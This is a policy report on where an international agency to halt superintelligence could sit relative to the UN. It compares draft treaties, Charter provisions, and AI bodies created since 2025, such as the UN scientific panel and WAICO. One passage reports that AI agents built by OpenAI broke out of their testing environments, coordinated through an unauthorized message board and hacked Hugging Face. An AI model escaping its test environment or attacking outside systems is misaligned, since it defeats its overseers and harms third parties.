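# Where to house an international agency for halting superintelligence: inside or outside the United Nations

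## What a halt agency would do and the three places it could sit

A halt agency is a proposed international body that would verify, and help enforce, a treaty stopping the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed the best humans at essentially all cognitive work. No known system meets that definition, and no halt agency exists, though there are draft treaties that would create one. Some of the most complete drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposal justifies a halt on the grounds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

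Governments that took up such a treaty would have to decide where to house its agency. They could make it part of the United Nations (UN) system, tie it to the UN more loosely, or run it themselves outside the UN.

### The work of the agency

A halt agency would start by counting the specialized chips that AI companies use to train their models. The drafts use one of these chips, Nvidia's H100, as a unit of measure. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give each state 120 days from entry into force (when the treaty starts to bind its parties) to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, and move it into facilities open to inspection. The state would give the agency a register of these chips and update it every 90 days. The draft would also restrict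 training runs, the long computations that produce a model, according to how many single steps of arithmetic they take. Runs above 10²⁴ steps would be illegal. States would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ steps in advance, and the agency could watch them and order a pause. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s because, although they can complete 10²² steps in about a week, they would need nearly two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would also visit undeclared sites. Once a majority of the agency's council approved such a "challenge inspection", the state concerned would have 24 hours to let them in. The council would then judge whether the state had broken the treaty, and it could demand that the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or take the matter to the UN.

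Where the agency sits has little effect on how its inspectors count chips. It has more effect on which countries must admit them, who votes on whether their reports show a violation, and who acts on that finding.

Where the agency sits has no bearing on whether a halt is wise. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in the MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that a halt would forgo useful AI, open some paths to authoritarian abuse and give up the American lead. They cite a 2023 survey in which a large minority of respondents at top AI conferences, 38 percent, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task.

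The choice of legal form would not make cheating easier to detect either. The commentary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* admits that a small team working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers would be hard to detect. A UN agency would find this just as hard as a group of allies would. Scher and colleagues believe that their checks would suffice if states adopted them today, but that advances in AI could weaken the checks and that the political will to adopt them is missing. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated both warnings in a version of the agreement published in conference proceedings the following July.

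### Three placements

A UN specialized agency, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), is a separate organization that has its own treaty and is linked to the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter.

An autonomous treaty organization also has its own treaty, but it is not a specialized agency. It may still have a relationship agreement with the UN, which sets out what it reports, how the two cooperate and where UN authority over it ends. One example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which carries out the 1997 ban on those weapons.

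A club body is an arrangement among selected states, with or without a treaty, that sets its own membership and has no constitutional tie to the UN. The clearest example that does inspection work has only two members, Brazil and Argentina, which monitor each other's nuclear material through a joint agency called ABACC. *The IAEA and the UN family* (Sharma, 1995) lists ABACC among the organizations outside the UN system. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would also start as a club, led by the United States and China, though they want nearly every country to join eventually.

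The agency could also be part of the UN itself. The Charter sets up six principal organs, including the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, and the fifteen-member Security Council. Articles 22 and 29 allow the Assembly and the Council to create subsidiary organs by a vote. The children's fund UNICEF began this way. It has no treaty or member states of its own. According to the United Nations, such funds and programmes rely on voluntary contributions, while specialized agencies also collect assessed dues.

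The General Assembly set up a subsidiary organ of this kind at its first session, in January 1946, when it created the UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose a system of international control. The commission issued several reports and came to an end in January 1952, as Sharma recounts. A subsidiary organ can be created quickly because no parliament has to ratify anything. But under Article 10 the Assembly can only make recommendations to states, so its organ could not oblige anyone to open a data centre to inspectors. The Security Council can impose inspections, as it did on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but any permanent member can veto them. A halt needs inspections in the United States and China, which are both permanent members, so both would have to sign an agreement accepting them.

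### What the Charter provides

Article 57 applies only to organizations that governments have established by agreement among themselves, and whose founding documents give them wide international responsibilities in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields". Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council, a UN organ of 54 elected states, then negotiates the terms of the relationship, and the General Assembly approves them. After that, the Council may consult the agency, send it recommendations and arrange to receive its reports, but it cannot give the agency orders.

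That list of fields does not include peace and security. A halt agency would fit Article 57 awkwardly, because it would exist to stop something its founders regard as a threat to everyone's survival, and its daily work would be handling inspections and violations. The words "related fields" leave some room. One specialized agency, the International Telecommunication Union, already covers information technology, and a treaty that also promised access to safe AI would look more like those that set up specialized agencies. But when governments faced a similar choice over nuclear energy in the 1950s, they put the new agency in what Sharma describes as a different category from the specialized agencies.

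If a halt agency were a UN specialized agency, its own members would decide what to spend and who pays. The General Assembly approves the UN's own budget and divides the bill among the members, but its powers over specialized agencies, set out in Article 17(3), are much weaker. It approves any financial arrangements between the UN and the agency, and it examines the agency's administrative budget "with a view to making recommendations". The UN's 193 member states therefore could not use the Assembly to cut off a halt agency's funding, but they would also have no duty to cover the shortfall if a large contributor stopped paying.

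Only the Security Council can issue binding orders. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, members give it primary responsibility for peace and security, and under Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. If the Council determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists, it can require measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting some or all trade, transport and communications with a country, or breaking off diplomatic relations. A worldwide ban on selling chips to a violator would clearly qualify. Under Article 42, the Council can also take military action.

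All of this is subject to the veto, the power of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to block any substantive decision. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement, which the Charter covers in a different chapter from Articles 39 and 41. So a permanent member caught in a secret training run could lawfully veto sanctions against itself, and the two countries that lead in AI are both permanent members.

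These powers do not depend on where a halt agency sits. The Council's decisions bind states, and Article 48 requires states to carry them out directly and through the agencies they belong to. Any UN member can bring a dangerous situation to the Council under Article 35, so even a two-country club could bring its findings there through either member. A formal tie to the UN can add a referral, an official report of a violation that comes from the agency itself and that no single government has to sponsor.

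### Degrees of being inside

People who say that an agency should be "in the UN" often have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. The IAEA, which is based in Vienna and inspects nuclear sites, is not a specialized agency, although *Specialized Agencies of the UN* (Paxton, 1988), a chapter of the *Statesman's Year-Book*, lists it as one. The United Nations lists it under "related organizations", along with the OPCW. The IAEA's web page *United Nations system* correctly describes the agency as both autonomous and "within the United Nations system".

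The confusion is understandable, because the official line between inside and outside is faint. A note to the United Nations' *UN System Chart* of March 2025 describes both specialized agencies and related organizations as "separate and independent from the United Nations". By that standard, neither the WHO nor the OPCW is part of the UN. The chart also marks the members of the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of organizations meet under the UN Secretary-General, and these members come from more than one category.

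| Body | Category on the UN chart | Own treaty and member states | Seat on the Chief Executives Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF | Fund or programme | No | Yes |
| WHO | Specialized agency | Yes | Yes |
| IAEA | Related organization | Yes | Yes |
| OPCW | Related organization | Yes | No |
| ABACC | None | Yes | No |

Drafters of a halt treaty could therefore accept or reject each link to the UN separately: reports to the General Assembly, a channel to the Security Council, comments on the budget, a seat on the board, and a share in the UN staff pension fund. But they would have to choose between a treaty open to all states and an arrangement among a few.

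### Five questions for each placement

A government comparing the placements would want to know who the members are, who decides, who enforces, how fast the agency can start, and what happens if a major power leaves.

A halt has to reach every country, but the agency can enforce it without having every country as a member. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a halt by those two countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else reached the same point. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the same proposal, has also argued that a coalition in control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could make a halt work without worldwide adoption. Taiwan is the awkward case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and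 has no seat at the UN.

The agency's own treaty would set its voting rules, and UN status constrains them less than one might expect. The International Monetary Fund is a UN specialized agency, and its richest members have the most votes. A halt agency of any type could give every state one vote, reserve seats for the leading AI powers, or let each of those powers block a decision. Deciding how much authority to give the agency is harder, because the states that matter most to a halt trust each other least. As the commentary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes, more centralization requires more trust between the parties.

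An agency with inspectors but no army can find and announce a violation, but it depends on others for enforcement. One option is the UN Security Council, whose orders bind every UN member, though any of its five permanent members can veto them. The other is for the agency's own members to impose sanctions together, which no country could veto but which wouldn't bind non-members.

Delay would make inspectors' work harder, because the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of three each year, on the figures that Scher and colleagues use. If states took three years to bring a treaty into force and research continued in the meantime, a model that needed 10²⁴ arithmetic operations at signing would need about a twenty-seventh of that by the time inspectors started work. The clusters they had to find would have shrunk in proportion. States can shorten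 the wait with a preparatory commission, a temporary body that builds the organization between signature and entry into force. The commission for the nuclear test ban is still operating because that treaty has not entered into force.

If the United States or China withdrew, the agency would lose money, access to a large share of the world's chips and probably the confidence of the remaining members. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters or disable them. A state leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse.

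## Draft halt treaties and the agencies they would create

Two published drafts describe a halt agency organ by organ. The first came out with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the second two months later. The drafts share much of their wording, including most of the preamble, and have the same fifteen-article plan. But the September draft would have a council of fifteen states run the agency, while the November draft would give that job to the United States and China.

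### The International Superintelligence Agency

The draft on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with the same three organs as the OPCW. Every member state has one vote in the Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year, adopts the budget and elects most of the Executive Council. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General tracks the chips and proposes changes to the technical rules.

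The Executive Council holds most of the power. Like the UN Security Council, it has fifteen seats, five for the Security Council's permanent members and ten for elected states. The Conference elects these ten for two-year terms, spread by region. No member has a veto. Each has one vote, and a simple majority decides nearly everything, including challenge inspections. Eight elected states could therefore send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre even if all five permanent members objected or were absent, since the quorum is two-thirds of the council, or ten members.

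The inspected state keeps some protection. Inspectors need its approval, and it can refuse challenge inspections beyond twenty a year, though a council majority can change that limit.

A majority can also change the limits on AI training. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Amending the treaty itself is far harder, because a single member can block an amendment by objecting. A government outvoted on thresholds therefore could not count on changing the voting rules. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept this arrangement.

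Besides taking the five seats from the UN, the ISIA would base its members' dues on the UN's scale, with a floor and a ceiling set by the council. But the draft has no relationship agreement with the UN and no duty to report to the General Assembly, so the ISIA would be an autonomous treaty organization whose members would have to settle its ties to the UN later. The draft also has no clause on entry into force, so it is unclear whether the agency could start work without, say, Russia.

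The drafters propose a new agency because, they say, AI has no existing body to build on. The governments that wrote the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could assign inspections to the IAEA, which had opened more than a decade earlier, in 1957. The drafters also admit that they are not well versed in international law, and they expect that governments would in practice spread these provisions over several treaties.

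A state that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to AI hardware. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The agency would normally refuse any sale of AI chips to a non-member. It would also have to authorize any transfer to non-members of other processors of the 28-nanometre generation or newer, which include those in ordinary phones and laptops.

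Members would not have to police outsiders themselves, but they would have to help, or at least not hinder, other members that took reasonable measures to do so. If there is credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is building superintelligence, Article XII, on "Protective Actions", allows any member to sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military force. The member should first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but may skip them in an emergency. The Executive Council reviews the action and can penalize a member that went too far.

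Members may go to the Security Council before using force, but they don't need its permission. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bases the right to act on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and stretches it to cover pre-emptive action against AI development. Members can promise one another not to treat such a strike as aggression, but they can't make that promise for a country that never joined, which would still have its own rights under the Charter.

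### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues replaced the ISIA with a much smaller structure. All the parties to their agreement form a "coalition", which has an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body but no conference of the parties. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. They decide by consensus, and each can veto anything the technical body does. They also appoint the technical body's director, set its budget and pay all its costs.

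Other members pay no dues and have no vote. The council may invite some of them to its discussions and may admit new council members. Scher and colleagues expect it to add other states with power or leverage over AI. MIRI sounded less sure in its May 2026 summary, which describes a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two.

Ordinary members have little power. The United States and China can amend the agreement on their own, and an amendment takes effect once they agree. Other members may submit recommendations, which the council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. A country that disliked an amendment could leave, but only on the same terms as in the September draft, so it would lose its large chip clusters.

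The ISIA has no veto, but this agreement gives one to each country. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both countries, so either can refuse to be inspected. The same rule would apparently let either country block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

Scher and colleagues deal with this by having each country verify compliance with its own intelligence services, so that neither depends on the agency for information. The technical body must also pass everything it receives to both countries, unfiltered. They took the idea from American and Soviet arms control treaties such as START I, under which each side monitored the other. If China caught the United States cheating and the council deadlocked, China could still impose sanctions, withdraw or take Protective Actions, which the agreement keeps almost unchanged from the September draft. That may deter cheating between two countries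 with large intelligence services, but it does little for a third country, which would have no independent way of knowing whether either of them was complying.

They give several reasons for so small a council. No agreement would work without the United States and China, which already lead in AI, and other powerful states will join only if it suits their interests, so the makeup of any larger council is best left to negotiation. Fewer members can also change the rules faster as the technology moves. And they wanted to centralize only what had to be central, so that each government would give up as little autonomy as possible. (They also compare the council to "the NPT's Board of Governors", which is a slip. That board belongs to the IAEA and has 35 members.)

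They also credit consensus with protecting the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It does, but it makes the limits just as hard to tighten. The Director-General's emergency changes would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved them. If the computation needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as fast as Scher and colleagues estimate, the council will have to tighten the limits repeatedly, and any member could block it from doing so.

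Much like the ISIA draft, the agreement would deny AI chips to states that stay out and allow the use of force against them. Scher and colleagues expect the two superpowers to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions where those offers fail. Taiwan is not counted as a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it could make a similar declaration about this agreement.

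The UN Security Council is again a place to appeal before using force. Scher and colleagues note in their commentary that the Chemical Weapons Convention's council brings serious cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and that their own proposed council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated". No article of their agreement requires this escalation. Because the proposed council acts by consensus, it could refer a case against the United States or China only with the accused country's consent, although any other member could still appeal to the UN on its own.

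A two-country council is attractive partly because it can grow out of smaller deals. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path that begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Each side then makes yearly confidential disclosures of its most consequential AI systems and gives advance notice of big training runs. The two negotiate the ban only after these steps. The early steps need only two signatures, whereas the ISIA would need enough members to fill a fifteen-seat council before it could order its first inspection.

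### Earlier treaty proposals

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), has closer ties to the UN but doesn't create an agency. It sets the same ceiling on training as the later drafts, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Members would then negotiate "in good faith" to create an agency that would verify compliance, adjust the ceiling and study how to control powerful AI. The agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

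The UN Secretary-General would act as depositary, the official who receives each country's ratification. Members would also have to report to the Security Council anyone they suspected of developing highly dangerous AI, whereas the two later drafts make an appeal to the Council optional. But the duty falls on governments, so the American government would be responsible for reporting American companies.

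The treaty would be open to every state and would enter into force sixty days after any two countries had ratified it. It would bind only the countries that ratified it, and it has no trade restrictions or other penalties for those that stay out. Miotti offers the text as a template for governments, arguing that many people had called for international control of AI but few had tried to draft a treaty for it.

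*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the arguments for "framework conventions", broad treaties that states fill in afterwards with more specific protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour this approach but still advise governments to specify verification at the start and to set up an institution to carry it out. Miotti's treaty departs from this advice by leaving the agency for later.

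Scholefield and colleagues also describe two proposals whose agencies would do more than enforce a halt. The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that creates an "international AI safety agency", and its first priority is for the United States and China to join, followed by the European Union. Tests for dangerous capabilities would help decide whether a model above 10²⁵ operations could go ahead. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Miotti used as a source, would create an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission. A joint laboratory would build the models above 10²³ operations, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵.

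The laboratory affects where to put the agency, because governments that might let a broad membership oversee chip counting would fight much harder over control of the only institution allowed to build the most powerful AI. Miotti and Wasil have also proposed such a laboratory, in a separate paper. Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty without one, under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

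### Separating the agency from the ban

All of these proposals put the rules and the agency into one treaty, or plan to. Nuclear law splits them between two, the IAEA's statute and the NPT, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) copies that arrangement. Its "IAEA for AI" is an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and spread the benefits of advanced AI. (Robert Trager and others had earlier proposed an organization that would certify whole countries rather than monitor companies.) Belfield's agency would not be a halt agency, because he wants it to promote advanced AI as well as make it safe.

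The "NPT for AI" is a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that had failed to meet the agency's standards. Belfield separates the agreement from the agency because each strengthens the other. The agency finds out who is complying, and the agreement gives countries a reason to comply. He thinks the agreement needs active participation only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which dominate the supply chain.

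Belfield sees advantages in having every leading AI country in one agency, but thinks an agency of American allies is more likely because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at American chip controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency might be adequate for setting standards, but it would be close to useless for a halt because Chinese companies could carry on.

Separating inspection from the export ban would still be useful for a halt. An agency open to every state and formally tied to the UN could carry out inspections, while a club of chip-making countries ran the export ban. Taiwan could join the club without a seat at the UN. If a major power left the ban, the agency would still exist, with its own treaty and budget.

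### Whether two countries are enough

The obvious objection to the MIRI agreement is that two rivals would make rules for everyone without consulting them. Countries that joined would have duties but no vote, and those that refused would lose access to AI chips. Critics already complain that the NPT unfairly allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others, and Belfield expects the same complaint about his chip agreement. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large buyers of chips, as countries that could resent it.

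Resentment would make the ban harder to enforce, because a government that had no say in it would have less reason to stop chip smuggling. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that when governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, the activity moves to where nobody is watching. The argument concerns downloadable models, but the evidence on smuggling also applies to a ban on training. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At $500,000 for sixteen, that is roughly 5,000 chips. Somebody who gathered them in one place could pass the drafts' limit of 10²⁴ operations within a week, even with the chips running at half their rated speed.

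The reply is that the United States and China hold most of the hardware a halt would cover. Gomes cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. An agreement between the two would bring about nine-tenths of the large-scale hardware under inspection, and they could negotiate it without waiting for 190 other governments.

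This argument supports starting with two countries, but not limiting the coalition to them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by those two without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years. The nine-tenths figure also covers only existing chips, and the supply of new ones depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The coalition would need the cooperation of all four for as long as the halt lasted, possibly decades, and council seats would be an obvious incentive to offer them. But each new seat would add another veto unless the members gave up the consensus rule.

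### Where each draft would put its agency

None of the treaty texts provides for a UN specialized agency, and Scholefield and colleagues mention no such proposal from PauseAI or Bilge. In the table, a dash marks a point that their review leaves out, and "silent" marks one that the draft or proposal itself leaves open.

| Draft | Agency | Who decides | Part for the Security Council | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
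| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | International Superintelligence Agency | Council of 15, mostly by majority | Optional appeal before force | Autonomous treaty organization; silent on a relationship agreement |
| Scher and colleagues | Coalition Technical Body | United States and China, by consensus | Optional appeal before force | Club body, with wider membership later |
| Miotti | Left to later negotiation | Silent | Members must report suspected developers | Silent; probably an autonomous treaty organization |
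| PauseAI | International AI safety agency | – | – | Probably an autonomous treaty organization |
| Bilge | International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission | – | – | Probably an autonomous treaty organization |
| Belfield, "IAEA for AI" | International AI Agency | Silent | Silent | Probably a club body of American allies |
| Belfield, "NPT for AI" | None of its own; uses the International AI Agency | Silent | Silent | Club body of chip-producing states |

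## The AI bodies governments have set up since 2025

The halt treaties are still drafts, but since 2025 governments have created a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI inside the UN, signed a treaty for a new AI organization in Shanghai, and started a dialogue on AI between the United States and China. Only the specialized-agency option remains unused. None of these bodies can inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop training a model, and they were not designed to.

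### A panel and a conference inside the UN

The UN's plans began with an expert group that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023 to advise him on AI. The group delivered its final report in September 2024. In his launch message, published in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*, Guterres listed its main recommendations: a scientific panel, a global dialogue, a fund and a training network for poorer countries, an exchange for technical standards, a framework for data, and a "small AI Office" at the UN to help with the rest. He did not list an agency with powers over states or companies.

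The General Assembly acted on the first two in August 2025, when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members review existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI and write a yearly report. The Assembly wanted these reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may warn that a kind of training is dangerous but leaves governments to decide whether to ban it.

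In September 2026 the panel described one such danger. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel explained how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A halt agency would have wanted to send inspectors to OpenAI, but the panel could only write about what had happened.

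The Assembly confirmed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. But a halt agency that the Assembly created over American opposition would start without access to most of the hardware it needed to inspect, because that hardware is in the United States.

The Global Dialogue is a conference where governments exchange views on how to govern AI. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in an international debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The two leading AI powers disagreed at the meeting. The United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow the gap between countries, as TNW's *29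 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported. A halt would hinder both the faster development that the United States wanted and the wider spread of AI that China wanted.

The UN has also begun work on the training network, which now has 27 centres in five regions. Guterres hopes the fund will attract about $3 billion in initial pledges, but no donor has publicly pledged money.

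### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met to sign the agreement establishing it in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. That makes it an autonomous treaty organization, like the OPCW.

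The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, by TNW's count. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total later reached 38. The United States is not a member. China says it would welcome more members, but analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western arrangements such as the G7. The agency of American allies that Belfield expected would instead leave out China.

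China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and was the first to do so. The Russian government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date on which both the agreement and the Russian decree took effect, though the date may apply only to the decree. If the agreement did take effect that day, WAICO came into legal existence a little over four months after signature. A halt agency would probably take longer, because WAICO's members risked little by ratifying. Nothing in its announced functions would require them to admit inspectors or give up hardware.

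WAICO's ties to the UN are so far political. Guterres attended the signing and told a conference in Shanghai the next day that WAICO was a "natural development" of a governance initiative Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Klerk.ru says WAICO will treat the UN as its central platform. But the Chinese government is the depositary, whereas Miotti's draft treaty would give that role to the UN Secretary-General. None of the official summaries mentions a relationship agreement with the UN, although WAICO could negotiate one later.

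WAICO's purposes are very different from halting superintelligence. It is supposed to align technical standards, help AI systems work together and encourage open-source development, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November that it would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

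WAICO's scope is also too narrow. According to Kazakhstan's summary of the agreement, in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, its work on governance, standards and safety is limited to civilian AI. A halt would have to cover military projects too, or governments could build superintelligence in their defence ministries. WAICO's members could amend their treaty, but countries that joined to get more AI would have little reason to turn the organization into an agency for stopping it.

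### The dialogue between the United States and China

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, and both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two countries have not opened negotiations on superintelligence in the sense that the halt treaties use the word. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The Chinese government called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

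The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the incident channel as a plan. He said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

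Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He expects an AI agent breaking into websites in either country to qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

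Such a channel would carry only what a government chose to disclose, usually after something had gone wrong. Inspectors enforcing a halt would have to find what a government was hiding, preferably before it finished training a dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to a ban, and the September announcements resemble its start. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, doubts that the two countries will go much further soon. He told a panel that the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

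### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September, two days before the White House announcement, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened the meeting and argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise with harmful as well as peaceful uses, which would make it a matter for the Council. A halt agency would benefit if other members accepted this argument. But before imposing sanctions, the Council would have to find that a particular country's data centre threatens the peace, which is much harder than agreeing to put AI on the agenda.

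The United States wanted no new authority. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as The Indian Express reported. His science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Council and similar bodies should share best practices that help countries build their own expertise, and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In January the United States had announced its withdrawal from dozens of international organizations.

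Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, took almost the opposite position on institutions and called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also wanted governments to "attach equal importance to development and security", which seems hard to reconcile with a halt.

The outside speakers made more detailed requests, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

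Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has also proposed a forum led by the United States, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. A strict version of that rule could amount to a halt if, as MIRI believes, nobody can make superintelligence safe with present methods. But Altman placed this duty on companies, and a company that judges its own evidence has an incentive to find it strong enough.

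Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closest to describing the work of a halt agency. He wanted systems that would let states assess the most advanced models and verify one another's commitments, starting with narrow ones that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other countries of serious incidents. Experience with verifying narrow commitments would better prepare governments to verify broader ones, though checking how someone uses a model differs from checking that nobody is training a bigger one.

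Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought it was dangerous to concentrate AI in a few hands. He called for wider use of open-source AI and warned against narratives based on fear. His company had defended itself against OpenAI's agents with a Chinese model, which he said had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. Restrictions can hold back defenders as well as attackers, which is a difficulty for any system of control. A halt on training would at least leave defenders with the models they already had.

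### The call from Barbados

Guterres went further two months later. On 23 November, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN hosted with Barbados, he asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported. At his closing press conference that day he asked for less, calling on governments to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

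The "independent oversight" Guterres described was looser than an international inspectorate. Independent evaluators would test advanced models, and governments would report serious incidents across borders. Each country would keep its own approach, so long as it was compatible with the others. The summit left out military AI. Guterres also said that the purpose was "not to stop innovation or spread fear", which suggests he was not proposing a halt.

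The hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He intends to advise his successor to make control of AI a priority, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, but the successor will inherit a deadline that no major power has accepted. Guterres also wants a ban on autonomous weapons, and governments had just extended their Geneva talks on those weapons to 2028.

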